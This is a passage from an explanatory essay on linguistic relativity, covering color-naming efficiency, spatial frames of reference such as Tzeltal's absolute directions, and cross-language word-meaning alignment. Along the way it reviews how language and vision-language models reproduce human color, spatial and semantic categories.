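Suppose a speaker names one of eight equally likely shades of blue, numbered in equal steps from 1 (lightest) to 8 (darkest). The listener guesses the average of the shades that the word covers. We can measure imprecision by the average squared distance between the guess and the true shade, and complexity by the information, in bits, that the word carries about the shade. If one word covers shades 1 to 4, the listener guesses 2.5 and misses by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, so the average squared error is 1.25.

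| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all eight shades | 0 | 5.25 |
| Two words, for shades 1–4 and 5–8 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Two words, for odd and even shades | 1 | 5 |
| Four words, for two neighboring shades each | 2 | 0.25 |
| A word for every shade | 3 | 0 |

The vocabulary with words for odd and even shades is a bad one because it is as complex as the division into light and dark but has four times the error. Which of the others is best depends on how much precision matters. Suppose the best vocabulary is the one with the lowest total of complexity plus λ times error. At λ = 0.2, one word is best, as in English. At λ = 0.5, the division into light and dark is best, as in Russian, with a total of 1.625. At λ = 2, four words are best. So languages can differ a great deal and still use their words efficiently.

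Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, applied a similar idea to the World Color Survey. They scored each language by how well its words grouped similar colors and separated dissimilar ones, then shifted the whole system around the hue circle, keeping its shape, and scored it again. Most languages scored higher in their real position than in any shifted one. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used information theory to describe the trade-off, measuring both complexity (in bits, as in the example) and precision as information. The surveyed languages and English lay close to the theoretical limit, where no vocabulary of the same complexity could be much more precise. When the researchers gradually increased the weight on precision, the best vocabulary gained new categories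 in an order that partly resembled Berlin and Kay's.

The account is compatible with some relativism. It does not fix the exact position of a border, because many vocabularies are near-optimal. If the division in the example comes after shade 3 instead of shade 4, the cost at λ = 0.5 rises only from 1.625 to about 1.70. The account also does not determine how much a community values precision or which colors its members discuss most. If people talked mainly about pale shades, they would benefit from more precise words for them.

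The efficiency account explains agreement between languages by their speakers' shared perceptual map. That map describes human vision, which uses three kinds of color-sensitive cell. A species with different eyes would have a different map, and its most efficient color vocabulary could differ too. Efficient color naming is therefore better evidence that similar learners form similar categories than that the structure of the world would lead any learner to the same ones.

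### Recovering the color map from text

Language models are useful here because many of them have learned only from text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the vectors that such models assign to English color words with the positions of the same colors on the perceptual map. Representational similarity analysis showed that the two arrangements were significantly alike, more so for warm colors than for cool ones. Since the models had never seen a color, the way people write about colors must carry information about how the colors look.

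Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, repeated this comparison and added images. They counted how often pairs of colors appeared near each other in small photographs, then made a map that placed colors that often appeared near each other close together. Both this map and the one they derived from language models resembled the perceptual map. They concluded that images and text lead to the same structure because both record the same world. But human vision affects both sources, because people wrote the text and camera designers chose sensors that record roughly the bands of light our eyes distinguish.

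Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colors are. The researchers used 14 colors whose similarity people had already rated, and described each by its hex code, the six-character code that specifies a color on web pages. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's. When they plotted the colors so that those GPT-4 rated more similar were closer together, the colors formed a color wheel.

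A hex code records the amounts of red, green and blue in a color, so a model could calculate the similarity of two colors from their codes without knowing anything about how colors look. To check this, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the codes with color names, and the correlation was still 0.79. With lists of words that people associate with each color, it fell to 0.53. Pictures of the colors gave 0.77, no better than the text. GPT-4 had also been trained on images, but it improved on the earlier models about as much for pitch and taste as for color, which suggests that the images did not cause the improvement.

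GPT-4 agrees substantially with people on this map because it learned to predict a huge body of text written by people who see the colors. The agreement shows how much information about color the text preserves, but it does not show that a learner without human text would arrive at the same map.

### Recovering each language's boundaries

A model could arrange colors correctly and still put the boundaries between color names in the wrong places. Marjieh and colleagues tested this with the World Color Survey's 330 colors. They had GPT-4 and earlier GPT models choose one of 15 names for each color's hex code, in English and in Russian, and compared the choices with those of 103 English and 51 Russian speakers who saw the colors.

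GPT-4 used both Russian words for blue, *goluboy* for lighter colors and *siniy* for darker ones, but it drew the border between them in a different place from Russian speakers. GPT-4 most often chose *goluboy* for 33 colors and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers most often chose *goluboy* for 26 and *siniy* for 29. *Goluboy* therefore covered about 65% of the blue region for GPT-4 and 47% for Russian speakers. In English, "turquoise" was GPT-4's main name for 46 colors, compared with 15 for people.

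Marjieh and colleagues measured the overall match with the adjusted Rand index, which scores how well two ways of grouping the colors agree. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers and 0.54 against Russian speakers. Two groups of English speakers, tested in different studies with slightly different methods, scored 0.73 to 0.75 against each other. GPT-4 divided the map in a recognizably human way, but it matched English speakers less closely than another group of English speakers did.

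When the researchers described the colors in other standard coordinates instead of hex codes, GPT-4's similarity ratings stayed accurate but its naming got worse. They suspect that the model learned to name colors largely from web pages, where hex codes are common. Its naming also depends on which names it can choose from. GPT-4 had supplied the list of 15 names itself, when the researchers asked it in each language for basic colors. Most of the names matched those that people listed. The Russian list already contained both blues, so GPT-4 only had to decide where to apply that distinction.

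Marjieh and colleagues point out that the model's English and Russian answers may differ because the language changes how the model represents colors, or because the two languages attach different names to the same representation. The efficiency account favors the second explanation for people. The study compared the languages only on naming, so its results don't show which explanation is right for the model. Researchers could test this by collecting similarity ratings in both languages and checking whether the model rates pairs that straddle the *goluboy* border as less alike in Russian.

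Vision-language models take images as well as text, so they can name colors they are shown. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed six small open models plain color samples and asked them to name each one. On 111 typical colors, the models matched the standard human names 83% to 100% of the time. On all 330 colors, many of them less typical, agreement with two mathematical models of human color naming fell to between 64% and 83%. In a larger set of 957 samples, 21 English names appeared in every model's answers and made up about two-thirds of all answers.

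The model's language part strongly influenced the color names it used. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four versions of one model that had the same image-processing part but language parts of different sizes. The 21 common names made up 73% of answers from the smallest version, 60% from the third and 79% from the largest. Since the image-processing part stayed the same, these differences must come from how the language part attaches words to its input.

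They then asked the models the same question in nine other languages and counted the color names that all the models shared. Chinese had 22 and English 21, but Spanish had 13, Russian 8, and French, Japanese and Korean 6 each. They attribute the differences to unequal training data, which is plausible, since related languages such as Spanish and French had such different counts. But the count is a poor measure of vocabulary, because a single model with weak French can remove a word from the French list. That list lacks *vert* (green), even though green was the most frequent color in the models' French answers.

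Unequal training also affects how reliably a model connects a color word to an object. In *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave a model a picture of two colored shapes, a text describing which item each color contained, and a question about what was inside one of the shapes. The text and the question could be in different languages. With both in English, the model was right 99.5% of the time. With a Mandarin text and an Arabic question, it was right 90% of the time, and the margin by which it preferred the correct answer fell by about half. Its accuracy was at least 98% between closely related languages. But a model could pass this test in Italian by treating *blu* as a translation of "blue", even if it didn't separate *blu* from *azzurro* where Italians do.

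The Russian results of Gomez-Villa and colleagues do not settle that question either. Their table of the most frequent names lists a single "blue" for Russian, at 51% of answers, and this English label does not show whether the models distinguished *goluboy* from *siniy*. The border between the two Russian blues is mainly a matter of lightness. Among the names that all the models shared in English, hue supplied 58% to 74% of the information the names carried about the color, and lightness supplied only 14% to 16%, except in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where it supplied 31%. If the models name colors in Russian as they do in English, they would tend to merge the two blues or draw the line between them poorly, and Qwen2.5 might do better than the rest.

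## Left, right, north and south: describing space across languages

Researchers can rank color vocabularies by how much each word tells a listener about the shade. Words for location are harder to rank because people can describe the same scene in several ways that are all true and equally exact. In *Can language restructure cognition?*, Majid, Bowerman and colleagues (2004) use a fork lying beside a spoon on a table to illustrate three *frames of reference*, which are coordinate systems for saying where one thing is in relation to another. Each frame gives a description of the fork's position that would become false under different conditions.

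| Frame | Description | Depends on | Viewer walks to the other side of the table | Someone turns the spoon around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | The fork is to the left of the spoon | The viewer's position | Becomes false | Stays true |
| Absolute | The fork is north of the spoon | Fixed bearings | Stays true | Stays true |
| Intrinsic | The fork is at the nose of the spoon | The spoon's own parts | Stays true | Becomes false |

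A relative description such as "the fork is to the left of the spoon" involves the fork, the spoon and a viewer. "The fork is to my left" involves only the fork and the speaker, so Majid and colleagues class it as intrinsic, with the speaker's body as the reference point instead of the spoon.

English speakers use relative and intrinsic descriptions for objects on a table and keep compass directions for geography. Mopan, a Mayan language of Belize, has only the intrinsic frame. Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, has only the absolute frame, and its speakers would say there is an ant on your "south leg". Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, has absolute terms based on the slope of the land. *Linguistic and Non Linguistic Coding of Spatial Arrays* (Brown and Levinson, 1993) describes their use in Tenejapa, where the land falls by more than 2,000 meters from south to north. Speakers there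 call the more southerly of two objects the "uphill" one, even on a level table. They have one term for both east and west, meaning "across the slope", and no expressions for "to the left of" or "to the right of".

Psychologists and linguists had predicted that no language would describe small spaces this way, because they thought spatial reasoning started from the human body. Brown and Levinson estimated that perhaps a third or more of the languages outside the main literate traditions of Europe and Asia do. But in *Returning the tables*, Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) report that more than 20 languages all drew on the same three frames, with some using one and others two or three. No language seems to have the relative frame without the intrinsic one. To use "left" relatively, speakers must already divide their own bodies into sides, much as an intrinsic description divides a spoon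 into parts.

Carstensen's *Précis of Universals and variation in language and thought* (2019) contrasts psychological research, which treats spatial reasoning, memory and navigation as shared across cultures and species, with linguistic research, which finds very diverse spatial meanings. Both can be right if people share a few frames of reference and each language uses some of them. Levinson and colleagues think all three frames probably have a basis in innate systems that guide most mammals.

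### The rotation experiments

Brown and Levinson tested whether Tzeltal speakers also use absolute directions to remember scenes when they are not describing them. They placed three toy animals in a row, all facing the participant's left or right, and asked the participant to remember them. After 30 seconds, the participant turned around, walked to a second table and tried to make the same row. Someone who had seen the animals face left, toward the north, could make them face left again, which was now south, or north again, which was now to the right. The experimenters drew attention to the order of the animals and avoided direction words, but they wanted to know which way the animals would face.

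In another task, the participant watched a toy man walk along a path, made the same half turn, and looked for that path in a maze. One path in the maze was correct in relative terms and another in absolute terms. The table shows how many people answered consistently in one frame, which in the animal task meant on at least four of the five trials.

| Task | Speakers | Absolute | Relative | Inconsistent |
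|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of animals | 27 Tzeltal | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Row of animals | 37 Dutch | 0 | 35 | 2 |
| Path in a maze | 25 Tzeltal | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Path in a maze | 39 Dutch | 0 | 38 | 1 |

These counts omit two Dutch speakers who faced the animals the same way on every trial, and two Tzeltal speakers whose maze answers mostly fitted neither frame. Brown and Levinson also excluded a Dutch speaker who had trouble telling left from right and gave many absolute answers.

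The absolute solution is surprising because the finished row looks like a mirror image of the original. In a separate test, Tzeltal speakers tended to treat mirror images as the same, accepting more than 60% of mirror-image parts as matching the real part of a figure. This may explain some of their inconsistency, but it can't easily explain the main result, because a person who ignored the difference between left-facing and right-facing animals would place them either way and would not keep them pointing north.

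Majid and colleagues report the same match between language and memory in ten communities. Speakers of seven languages that favor the absolute frame used it to solve such tasks, while speakers of Dutch, Japanese and Yukatek, a Mayan language of Mexico, used the relative frame. People's gestures follow the same pattern. In an Australian Aboriginal community, researchers filmed the same story told twice, two years apart, and the gestures matched in every compass direction, including that of a boat rolling over to the west.

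Children do not seem to find the relative frame the most natural. Tzeltal children use absolute words to relate objects to each other by the age of three and a half, whereas children learning European languages do not use "left" and "right" in this way until about 11 or 12.

### Surroundings or language

In Brown and Levinson's study, the Tzeltal speakers did the tasks on a veranda on their hillside and the Dutch speakers did them indoors. Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, suspected that the surroundings caused the difference in their answers. They gave the animal task to English-speaking students at the University of Pennsylvania. Ten students did it in a room with the blinds down, and most of them gave relative answers, as the Dutch had. Another ten did it with the blinds up and the university library in view, and 20 did it outdoors. About half the students in each of these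 two groups gave absolute answers. Compared with the blinds-down group, the difference was not quite significant for the blinds-up group (p = 0.056) but was significant for the outdoor group (p = 0.035).

Li and Gleitman then left the blinds up and put a toy landmark, a pair of kissing ducks, on the south side of the first table, to the student's right. On the second table, identical ducks stood either to the student's right or on the south side. The 20 students who saw them on the right answered like the Dutch speakers, and the 20 who saw them on the south side answered like the Tzeltal speakers.

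Li and Gleitman also pointed out that the instruction to make the row "the same" has two correct answers. With the blinds down, only 20% of the students asked what it meant, compared with 70% when they could see landmarks. Li and Gleitman concluded that people choose a frame according to the landmarks available, and that a community's words may reflect its habits of reasoning rather than cause them.

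Levinson and colleagues replied that some of the strongest absolute results came from indoor tests, including one with speakers of Arrernte, an Australian language, in a windowless room. They also repeated the animal task outdoors with 20 Dutch students, among large campus buildings. These students averaged 0.60 absolute answers out of five, compared with 0.55 for Dutch speakers indoors, so the landmarks made almost no difference.

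They had another explanation for the result with the ducks. A student who remembered that the animals were walking toward the ducks would give the absolute answer without thinking about south. This is an object-centered, or intrinsic, description, which English speakers use all the time. Turning the viewer around changes neither intrinsic nor absolute descriptions, so it cannot distinguish between them.

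The reply is less convincing about the outdoor result, which Levinson and colleagues admitted was puzzling. They argued that Li and Gleitman had made the task too easy by handing students the right three animals. In the standard version, participants choose three from a set of four, which keeps their attention on memory and away from the purpose of the experiment. But Brown and Levinson had also handed the Tzeltal speakers the right three animals. Levinson and colleagues also wrote that the students had no delay before rebuilding the row, but Li and Gleitman reported a 30-second delay.

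Surroundings alone are unlikely to explain the differences between communities. Mopan, Tzeltal and Yukatek are related languages whose speakers live in similar environments, yet they use different sets of frames of reference. City life does not explain the differences either, since Yukatek speakers are rural and still solve the tasks with a relative frame.

Levinson and colleagues also explain how language could affect memory. If you remember that the fork was to the left of the spoon, you can't later work out that it was to the north unless you also remember which way you were facing. People who will have to say "north" must therefore note the compass direction when they see the scene. Unlike temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, descriptions in the two frames can't be converted into each other without further information.

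The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that Tzeltal speakers must record bearings. They may also record left and right. Either answer counts as correct in the rotation tasks, so the tasks measure which frame people prefer. Measuring what people are able to do would require a task with only one correct answer. The evidence therefore fits an influence of language on habitual attention better than it fits linguistic determinism.

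### Which frame do vision-language models use?

Asking a vision-language model whether a ball is behind a car also leaves the frame of reference open. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called COMFORT to find out which frame such models use. The test also had to allow for differences within the relative frame, because a ball has no front of its own and speakers of different languages assign it one in different ways. The table shows how speakers would describe a red ball in two positions around a blue one.

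| Convention | Example language | Red ball on the far side of the blue ball | Red ball on the viewer's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | English | behind | right |
| Translated | Hausa (West Africa) | in front | right |
| Rotated | Tamil (South Asia) | behind | left |

Ordinary accuracy scores cannot show which convention a model follows, because any answer key has to be based on one. A model that followed Hausa usage perfectly would be marked wrong on questions about "in front" and "behind" if the answer key were based on English.

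Lee and colleagues instead compared each model's answers with the pattern each convention predicts. They made 36 pictures, moving the red ball around the blue one in steps of 10 degrees, and asked questions such as whether the red ball was in front of the blue one. For each picture, they divided the model's probability of "yes" by its combined probability of "yes" and "no". Because models tend to favor "yes", the researchers rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1.

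Each convention predicts a value of (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the angle between the ball's position and the direction the convention calls "in front". For a ball on the far side, the English convention gives θ = 180° and a prediction of 0, while the Hausa convention gives θ = 0° and a prediction of 1. A model with a rescaled value of 0.1 misses the English prediction by 0.1 and the Hausa one by 0.9. The researchers took the root mean square of these errors over all the pictures, then combined the results for the four words "left", "right", "in front" and "behind". They took the model to follow the convention with the smallest error.

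Six of the nine models clearly followed the English convention, and the other three, all from one family, showed no preference. The error for OpenAI's GPT-4o (multiplied by 100) was 27 under the English convention, 50 under the Hausa one and 56 under the Tamil one. Random answers would give an error of about 46.

The researchers then used objects with a front, such as a car, and added a person to the scene. When the question did not specify a viewpoint, the same six models' answers fitted the camera's frame better than the car's or the person's. For GPT-4o, the difference came mainly from "left" and "right". Its answers for "behind" fitted the car's frame about as well as the camera's.

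The models had learned the usual English preference, but they could not reliably switch frames the way English speakers do when they ask for the fork on *your* right. When a question specified the viewpoint of the car or the person, even the strong models were right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

Lee and colleagues also questioned GPT-4o in 109 languages, using only the pictures for the four main directions. It preferred the relative frame in nearly all of them, though its answers were close to random in a few, including Amharic, Kurdish and Konkani. Its answers in Tamil fit the English convention (error 40) better than the one Tamil speakers prefer (error 55), and its answers in Hausa fit the English convention (error 41) better than the Hausa one (error 53). Changing the language of the question therefore made the answers a little less regular but did not change the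 convention GPT-4o followed.

Lee and colleagues suspect that training data caused this, partly because developers often train multilingual models on captions machine-translated from English. A Hausa caption produced this way follows English usage. People can also acquire conventions from a second language. Lee and colleagues cite a study of Indigenous-language speakers in which those with better Spanish used the Spanish convention more often in their native language.

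The researchers translated the test questions by machine, so awkward wording may have contributed to the weak results in some languages. They also left out the absolute frame because it causes little ambiguity, so the results do not show whether a model could describe a table as a Tzeltal speaker would.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later work gives only partial information about its successors. *Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (2026) describes current models as reasonably good at using the viewer's frame of reference and much worse at using an object's own. But it bases this on COMFORT and another existing benchmark, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

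Text-only tests suggest that some spatial skills depend less on language than others. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on spatial problems in English, Chinese and Arabic, written separately in each language rather than translated. Performance varied moderately with the language, and least on tasks that required updating a position step by step. The problems tested whether the models could reason about space, not which frame of reference they would use.

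*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) expresses each scene in all three frames and in eight languages, so researchers can check whether a model handles some frames better than others. Its example of the relative frame is "The cup is to my left on the kitchen counter." Under Majid and colleagues' definition, this sentence is intrinsic because it relates the cup only to the speaker. A model could understand it and still be unable to work out what is to the left of the toaster from where the speaker stands.

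## Whether translated words keep the same neighbors across many languages

For most words, researchers have no outside standard like the perceptual color map or the compass to compare them with. English "rose" and its Chinese translation refer to the same flower, but *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (2026) points out that the word for it suggests romance in some languages and not in others. To find such differences on a large scale, researchers can take a list of words that translate one another, work out which of them are close together in each language, and check whether each word has the same neighbors across languages.

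Researchers usually measure closeness with *word embeddings*, vectors that a program computes from the contexts in which each word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. This gives each language its own similarity structure.

### The neighbors of a thousand words

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from ten language families. Their translations came from NorthEuraLex, a dictionary-based database of northern Eurasian languages, and their embeddings came from each language's Wikipedia. To score a pair such as "beautiful" and French *beau*, they found the nearest neighbors of "beautiful" in English and measured how close the French translations of those neighbors were to *beau*.

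| Neighbor in English | Similarity to "beautiful" | French translation | Similarity to *beau* |
|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 0.55 | *multicolore* | 0.22 |
| love | 0.53 | *aimer* | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | *fin* | 0.20 |

The alignment score is the correlation between the two columns of similarities. For these three neighbors alone it would be about 0.16, because "love" comes second in English and first in French. Thompson and colleagues then repeated the calculation starting from the French neighbors and averaged the two correlations.

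Across 201 pairs of Dutch and English words, the scores correlated moderately (0.33) with people's ratings of how similar the two words were in meaning. Even a perfect translation would score well below 1, because embeddings vary with the text they are trained on. When Thompson and colleagues compared English embeddings trained on two different bodies of text, the average score was 0.53.

Numbers, units of time and close relatives such as "daughter" and "aunt" aligned best, scoring between 0.49 and 0.84. The researchers had expected a universalist to predict the best alignment for natural kinds and concrete things in general, because everyone can see them, but "dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. Concrete words did not align significantly better or worse than abstract ones. That result is in dispute, since Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability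 characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones across 35 languages.

Thompson and colleagues explain the pattern by the internal structure of each domain. Words for close relatives differ in a few ways, such as sex and generation, and "five" has the same relation to "ten" in any language that counts in tens. But counting in tens is a cultural invention. Danish keeps traces of an older system based on twenties, and its word for 60 comes from "three times twenty". These irregular Danish numbers aligned less well with other languages than the regular ones did. The high scores for numbers are therefore due in large part to the spread of one counting system.

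Languages also aligned better when their societies shared more of 92 non-linguistic cultural traits, even after controlling for geographic distance and the history of the languages. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment. Differences in alignment should have been random if languages merely attached labels to the same ready-made concepts.

### One word for the sun and the moon

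The earlier *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics* (Youn, Sutton and colleagues, 2015) reached a more universalist conclusion using dictionaries instead of embeddings. Youn and colleagues assumed that two meanings are close if many languages use one word for both. In Lakhota, a language of the northern United States, *wi* means both "sun" and "moon". Japanese links the sun to divinity instead, and !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, links it to thirst. The team translated 22 words for things in the sky and the landscape into 81 languages, chosen to represent different families and regions, then translated the results back to find their other meanings. They picked this vocabulary because speakers' surroundings should influence it most, which makes it a hard test for universalism.

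The meanings formed three clusters, one about water, one about stone and mountain, and a looser one connecting the earth with the sky, fire, wind, and spans of time such as the day and the year. Youn and colleagues then grouped the languages by region, climate, terrain, or whether they had a written literature, and drew a tree for each group with closely related meanings on neighboring branches. To compare two trees, they took every set of three meanings and checked whether the same two were closest in both trees. In every group, "sea" and "salt" were closer to each other than either was to "sun".

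The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56% of these sets of three meanings. Any of the three possible pairs in a set could be the closest, so scrambled trees would disagree on about 67%. The shared structure is therefore real but weak. Youn and colleagues also found that groups of languages differed no more than random samples of languages would, and concluded that environment and culture had no significant influence. That conclusion is less secure because each group contains only some of the 81 languages. Random samples of the same size also differ a great deal, so a moderate influence of climate or culture could go unnoticed.

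Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their results contrast with those of Youn and colleagues, but the two studies measured agreement at different levels of detail. Youn and colleagues pooled many languages before comparing them, which averages out each language's peculiarities, and they tested broad groupings. Thompson and colleagues compared languages two at a time and looked at the finer ordering of each word's neighbors. For example, "salt" can be closer in meaning to "sea" than to "sun" in every language, while its exact neighbors vary with cooking, trade and religion.

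### 196 concepts in 81 languages

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, extended the comparison to 81 languages, a different set from Youn's, and to 196 concepts from the Swadesh list, a standard inventory of basic vocabulary. They used two language models, mBERT and XLM-R-large, each trained on many languages at once. They entered each word by itself, took the vector from the model's last layer, and subtracted the average vector for that language. They then compared the languages by representational similarity analysis, turned into a score of dissimilarity:

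d = 1 − ρ[u(Dᵢ), u(Dⱼ)]

Dᵢ is the table of dissimilarities between concepts in language i, and u(Dᵢ) lists each pair of concepts once, which gives 19,110 pairs for 196 concepts. ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. A score of 0 means both languages rank the pairs identically, 1 means the rankings are unrelated, and 2 means one is the reverse of the other. For example, if there are only three concepts and both languages put "dog" and "bird" closest together, but one ranks "bird" and "river" second and the other ranks "dog" and "river" second, the correlation is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

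The average dissimilarity over all 3,240 pairs of languages, adjusted for distance and relatedness, was 0.910 in mBERT and 0.932 in XLM-R-large, equivalent to rank correlations of only about 0.09 and 0.07. The agreement is still greater than chance. Wang and colleagues scrambled the concept labels 2,000 times, and the true labels gave a lower dissimilarity than every scrambled version in each of their four concept domains.

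| Domain | Examples | Dissimilarity in mBERT | Dissimilarity in XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-Cultural | red, four, wide, wash, rope | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Grammar & Function | this, who, many | 0.892 | 0.967 |
| Biological Core | hand, eat, mother | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Nature & Motion | dog, tree, river, swim | 0.924 | 0.977 |

Sociocultural meanings ranked first and nature and motion last in both models, but the order of the other two categories differed. This is the reverse of what one would expect if nature fixed concepts and culture made them vary, because dogs and rivers are much the same in Iceland and India while customs differ.

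Part of the surprise comes from the domain's name. "Socio-Cultural" covers colors, numbers, sizes, units of time and everyday actions, and has little to do with institutions or customs. Kinship belongs to "Biological Core". Many of the sociocultural words form tight systems, such as "wide" and "narrow" or the numbers from one to five, and Thompson and colleagues had already found that structured vocabulary aligns best. Words for nature may vary because people in different places deal with the same things differently. Two communities could agree about which animals are dogs, but their words for "dog" would have different neighbors if one mostly wrote about dogs as pets and the other as hunters. That would not be evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns the category and not everything people associate with it.

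Wang and colleagues also compared the differences between languages with geographic distance and with relatedness, which they estimated from how similar the languages' words sound. For sociocultural meanings, dissimilarity rose by 0.011 in mBERT and 0.008 in XLM-R-large for each standard deviation of geographic distance. It did not rise consistently in any other domain, and it fell slightly for nature and motion in mBERT. Less related languages differed more in every domain, by 0.016 to 0.026 per standard deviation. Sociocultural meanings, which agreed best on average, also varied most reliably with geography. Other researchers have reported the same combination for emotion words.

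### What could raise or lower these scores

Training the models on many languages together probably raised the agreement. Such a model uses the same parameters for every language, so some of the similarity may come from the model and not from the languages. Thompson and colleagues avoided this by using embeddings from each language's own text. Joint training also affects the finding about relatedness, because related languages often spell words alike. Wang and colleagues illustrate that finding with Dutch and Afrikaans, which had more similar vectors than Dutch and Basque for "who", "when", "how" and "what". Dutch and Afrikaans spell all four words identically. Each word was entered without context, so mBERT received the same input in both languages and had to produce the same vector, apart from the adjustment for each language's average.

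Entering words by themselves probably lowered the agreement, because these models learn from running text and a single word gives them little context. In Javanese, more than half of the vectors were identical, so Wang and colleagues dropped the language. They also dropped 11 concepts, including "moon" and "star", because each had an all-zero vector in at least one language. Less obvious errors would remain in the data and weaken every correlation.

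Such errors may also explain part of the difference between the domains. If the scores reflected the languages themselves, both models should rank pairs of languages by similarity in roughly the same order. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.53 for sociocultural meanings but only 0.21 for nature and motion, which suggests that the nature scores are noisier. Word frequency could also contribute. In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues compared the vectors of individual words directly and controlled for how common each word is in English. The difference between the domains nearly vanished in mBERT, but not in XLM-R-large. They caution that this analysis used a different measure, so it cannot show whether the main result depends on frequency.

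The word list can either raise or lower the measured agreement between languages. Its 207 original entries follow English glosses, so a distinction that English lacks, such as the one between *nehta* and *kkita*, has no entry of its own. When a language offered several words for one gloss, Wang and colleagues averaged their vectors. Indonesian, for example, has one "we" that includes the listener and another that does not, and averaging would blur them. Both practices hide differences and so raise agreement. But the list also separates "foot" from "leg", so a language with a single word for both would have the same vector twice. This would lower its agreement with English, reflecting a real difference between the languages.

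The choice of languages probably raised the agreement as well. Wang and colleagues needed languages that mBERT covers, and their sample includes no indigenous language of the Americas or Australia, such as Tzeltal or Guugu Yimithirr, whose speakers use absolute directions to describe the layout of a table. The sample also counts the two written standards of Norwegian as separate languages.

How concepts are grouped into domains cannot change the overall score, but it can change which domain ranks first. Wang and colleagues tested this with a second classification, based largely on existing databases. It moved 22 of the original 207 concepts, including the numbers one to four, which left the sociocultural domain. The gap between sociocultural meanings and nature shrank from 0.050 to 0.038 in mBERT and from 0.055 to 0.035 in XLM-R-large. In trials on an earlier set of mBERT vectors, with only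 21 concepts in every domain, the gap remained about 90% of the time.

The contrast is therefore fairly robust to how the concepts are sorted, but less so to how the words are measured. Wang and colleagues say that it agrees with the results of Thompson and colleagues, but the match is partial. Both studies found low agreement for natural kinds. However, Thompson and colleagues also found low agreement for common actions and artifacts, which Wang and colleagues count as sociocultural, and high agreement for kinship, which Wang and colleagues do not. Based on two language models, Wang and colleagues predict that people's own judgments of similarity will show the same contrast between the domains, but they collected no such judgments.

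### Whether grammatical gender changes a noun's neighbors

Comparing words' neighbors across languages can also test the relativist claim that grammatical gender affects how speakers think about objects. Many languages assign a gender to every noun, including those for objects. "Key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. Boroditsky and colleagues reported in 2003 that German speakers tended to describe keys with words such as "hard" and "jagged", and Spanish speakers with words such as "elegant" and "fragile", although both groups answered in English. Other researchers later failed twice to replicate this.

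Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, reasoned that if grammatical gender affects how people see objects, it should also affect the words they use around the nouns for those objects. A program could then guess a noun's gender from its embedding. But embeddings can also reveal gender through grammatical agreement, as in the Spanish *la llave bonita* ("the pretty key"), where the article and adjective are feminine. Kann therefore reduced every word in the Wikipedias of nine languages to its dictionary form, which turns the phrase into *el llave bonito*, and computed embeddings from the resulting text. The test nouns were all inanimate.

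With ordinary text, the program beat always guessing the more common gender by up to 30 percentage points, but with dictionary forms it never did significantly better than that. A second test scored how masculine or feminine each noun's contexts were. The correlation between these scores and Spanish grammatical gender was 0.85 for ordinary text and 0.07 for dictionary forms.

This is good evidence against the claim about adjectives. Any mistakes in reducing words to dictionary forms would have left clues to gender behind, which would have helped the program. But when Kann reduced only the surrounding words and left the nouns as they were, the correlation for Russian was 0.42, which is not small, though Kann reports no significant correlation in that condition. Encyclopedia articles may also be a poor place to look for a habit of describing keys as elegant.

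Kann found that gender agreement in ordinary text is enough on its own to shift a noun's embedding. Thompson and colleagues compared word neighborhoods across languages with and without grammatical gender, so some of the differences they found may come from grammar rather than meaning.

### Whether talking brings concepts together

If neighboring and culturally similar communities have more similar word meanings, contact between people may be one of the causes. In 1998, Markman and Makin tested on a small scale whether language makes people's concepts more alike. Pairs of people built LEGO models, and some of them talked while they worked. When they later sorted the pieces without using words, those who had talked agreed more about which pieces were similar. But talking also meant cooperating, so the experiment could not separate the effect of words from that of working together.

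In *Mind Melds*, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) tested the effect of words without conversation. Two groups of students did a simple matching task with irregular shapes of two visibly different kinds. One group heard a nonsense name, "talp" or "gek", with each shape, and the other heard white noise. A third group skipped the task. All three groups then arranged 20 shapes on a screen, placing similar ones together. Suffill and colleagues measured how well two people's arrangements agreed using the rank correlation of the distances between shapes, much as Wang and colleagues compared languages.

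| Group | Average agreement, irregular shapes (129 students) | Average agreement, distorted circles and squares (122 people online) |
|---|---|---|
| No matching task | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Matching task with white noise | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Matching task with names | 0.20 | 0.35 |

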